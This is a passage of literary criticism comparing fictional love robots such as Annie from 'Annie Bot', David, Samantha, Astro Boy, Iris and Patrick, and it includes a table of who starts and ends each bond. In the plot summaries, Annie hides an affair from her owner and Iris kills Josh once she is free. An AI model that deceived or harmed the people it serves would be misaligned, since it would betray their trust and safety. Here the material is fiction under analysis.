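In Sierra Greer's novel *Annie Bot* (2024), Annie is a robot girlfriend who belongs to a man named Doug. She watches his moods closely, and his displeasure distresses her. She cooks, wears the clothes he picks and adjusts her desire for sex to match his. Doug has also set her to learn on her own, because he likes her to seem like a real woman.

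Doug wants Annie to have the inner life of a real woman without any of the inconvenience, though a real woman might also have kept secrets and left him. Annie becomes curious, sleeps with one of his friends and hides it from him. She runs away, and he gets her back and punishes her, but in the end she leaves him.

Hobby faced the same choice when he wanted a robot whose love was genuine, and he avoided Doug's trouble by making sure that David's love could never develop. If David could learn as Annie does, he might have decided that a mother who left him in a forest wasn't worth two thousand years of prayer. But Annie's freedom comes slowly, and she suffers for it. For most of the book she can imagine another life but still depends on Doug's approval. Being able to change may at first make things worse for a robot in that position, because she begins to mind how her owner treats her before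 she is able to leave.

Klara, the robot who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is as devoted to a sick girl named Josie as David is to Monica, but never demands that Josie love her in return.

### The characters compared

| Character | Who starts the bond | Who can end it | Can it move to someone else? | Can the robot change? | Who is abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | Monica, with Cybertronics's code | Nobody, without destroying him | No | Yes, but not in what he wants from Monica | David |
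| Samantha | She and Theodore, as they get to know each other | Either can leave, though her love may last | It extends to 641 others | Yes, very quickly | Theodore |
| Astro Boy | Tenma, who builds him to replace Tobio | Tenma sends him away | He becomes attached to a new family | He learns, but his body doesn't grow | Astro Boy, until Ochanomizu finds him |
| Andro | Talbot, by accident | Nobody, though VirlFriday can start again from an earlier state | Not once it has formed | Only through retraining from an earlier state | The copies who miss Talbot |
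| Marco's copy | Binary Desire, with Marco's agreement | Probably Binary Desire, by restoring an earlier state | Probably, with more alteration | Yes | Nobody by the end of the story |
| Freya | Her designers | Nobody, as far as she knows | To any human, but there are none | Yes, within her conditioning | Freya and her sisters |
| Iris | Josh, with the love link | Whoever controls her settings | Yes | Yes, once she is free of the app | Josh, whom she kills |
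| Patrick | Eli, with the love link | Whoever controls his settings | Yes, and Josh moves it to himself | He has little chance to | Patrick, when Eli dies |
| Annie | Doug, who buys her | Annie, eventually | She can make a life without Doug | Yes | Doug |

Robots are left behind when their love can't end and has nobody else to go to, as happens to David, Andro and Freya, but when the robot can change and get free, the human is left, as Theodore, Josh and Doug are. This is partly because a film in which everybody stays together happily is hard to sell. The pattern also follows from how the robots are designed, since a character who can leave has less to fear from the other one leaving.

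Astro Boy is only partly comparable to David. His creator, Tenma, abandons him even though Astro isn't programmed to stay attached to Tenma. Being able to love someone else therefore doesn't protect a robot from rejection, but it does let Astro recover afterwards.

Patrick is an exception. His love can move to someone else, which should have made him better off than David, but he kills himself within hours of losing Eli. He becomes attached to Josh because Josh has the phone, whereas Astro Boy becomes attached to Ochanomizu because Ochanomizu is good to him.
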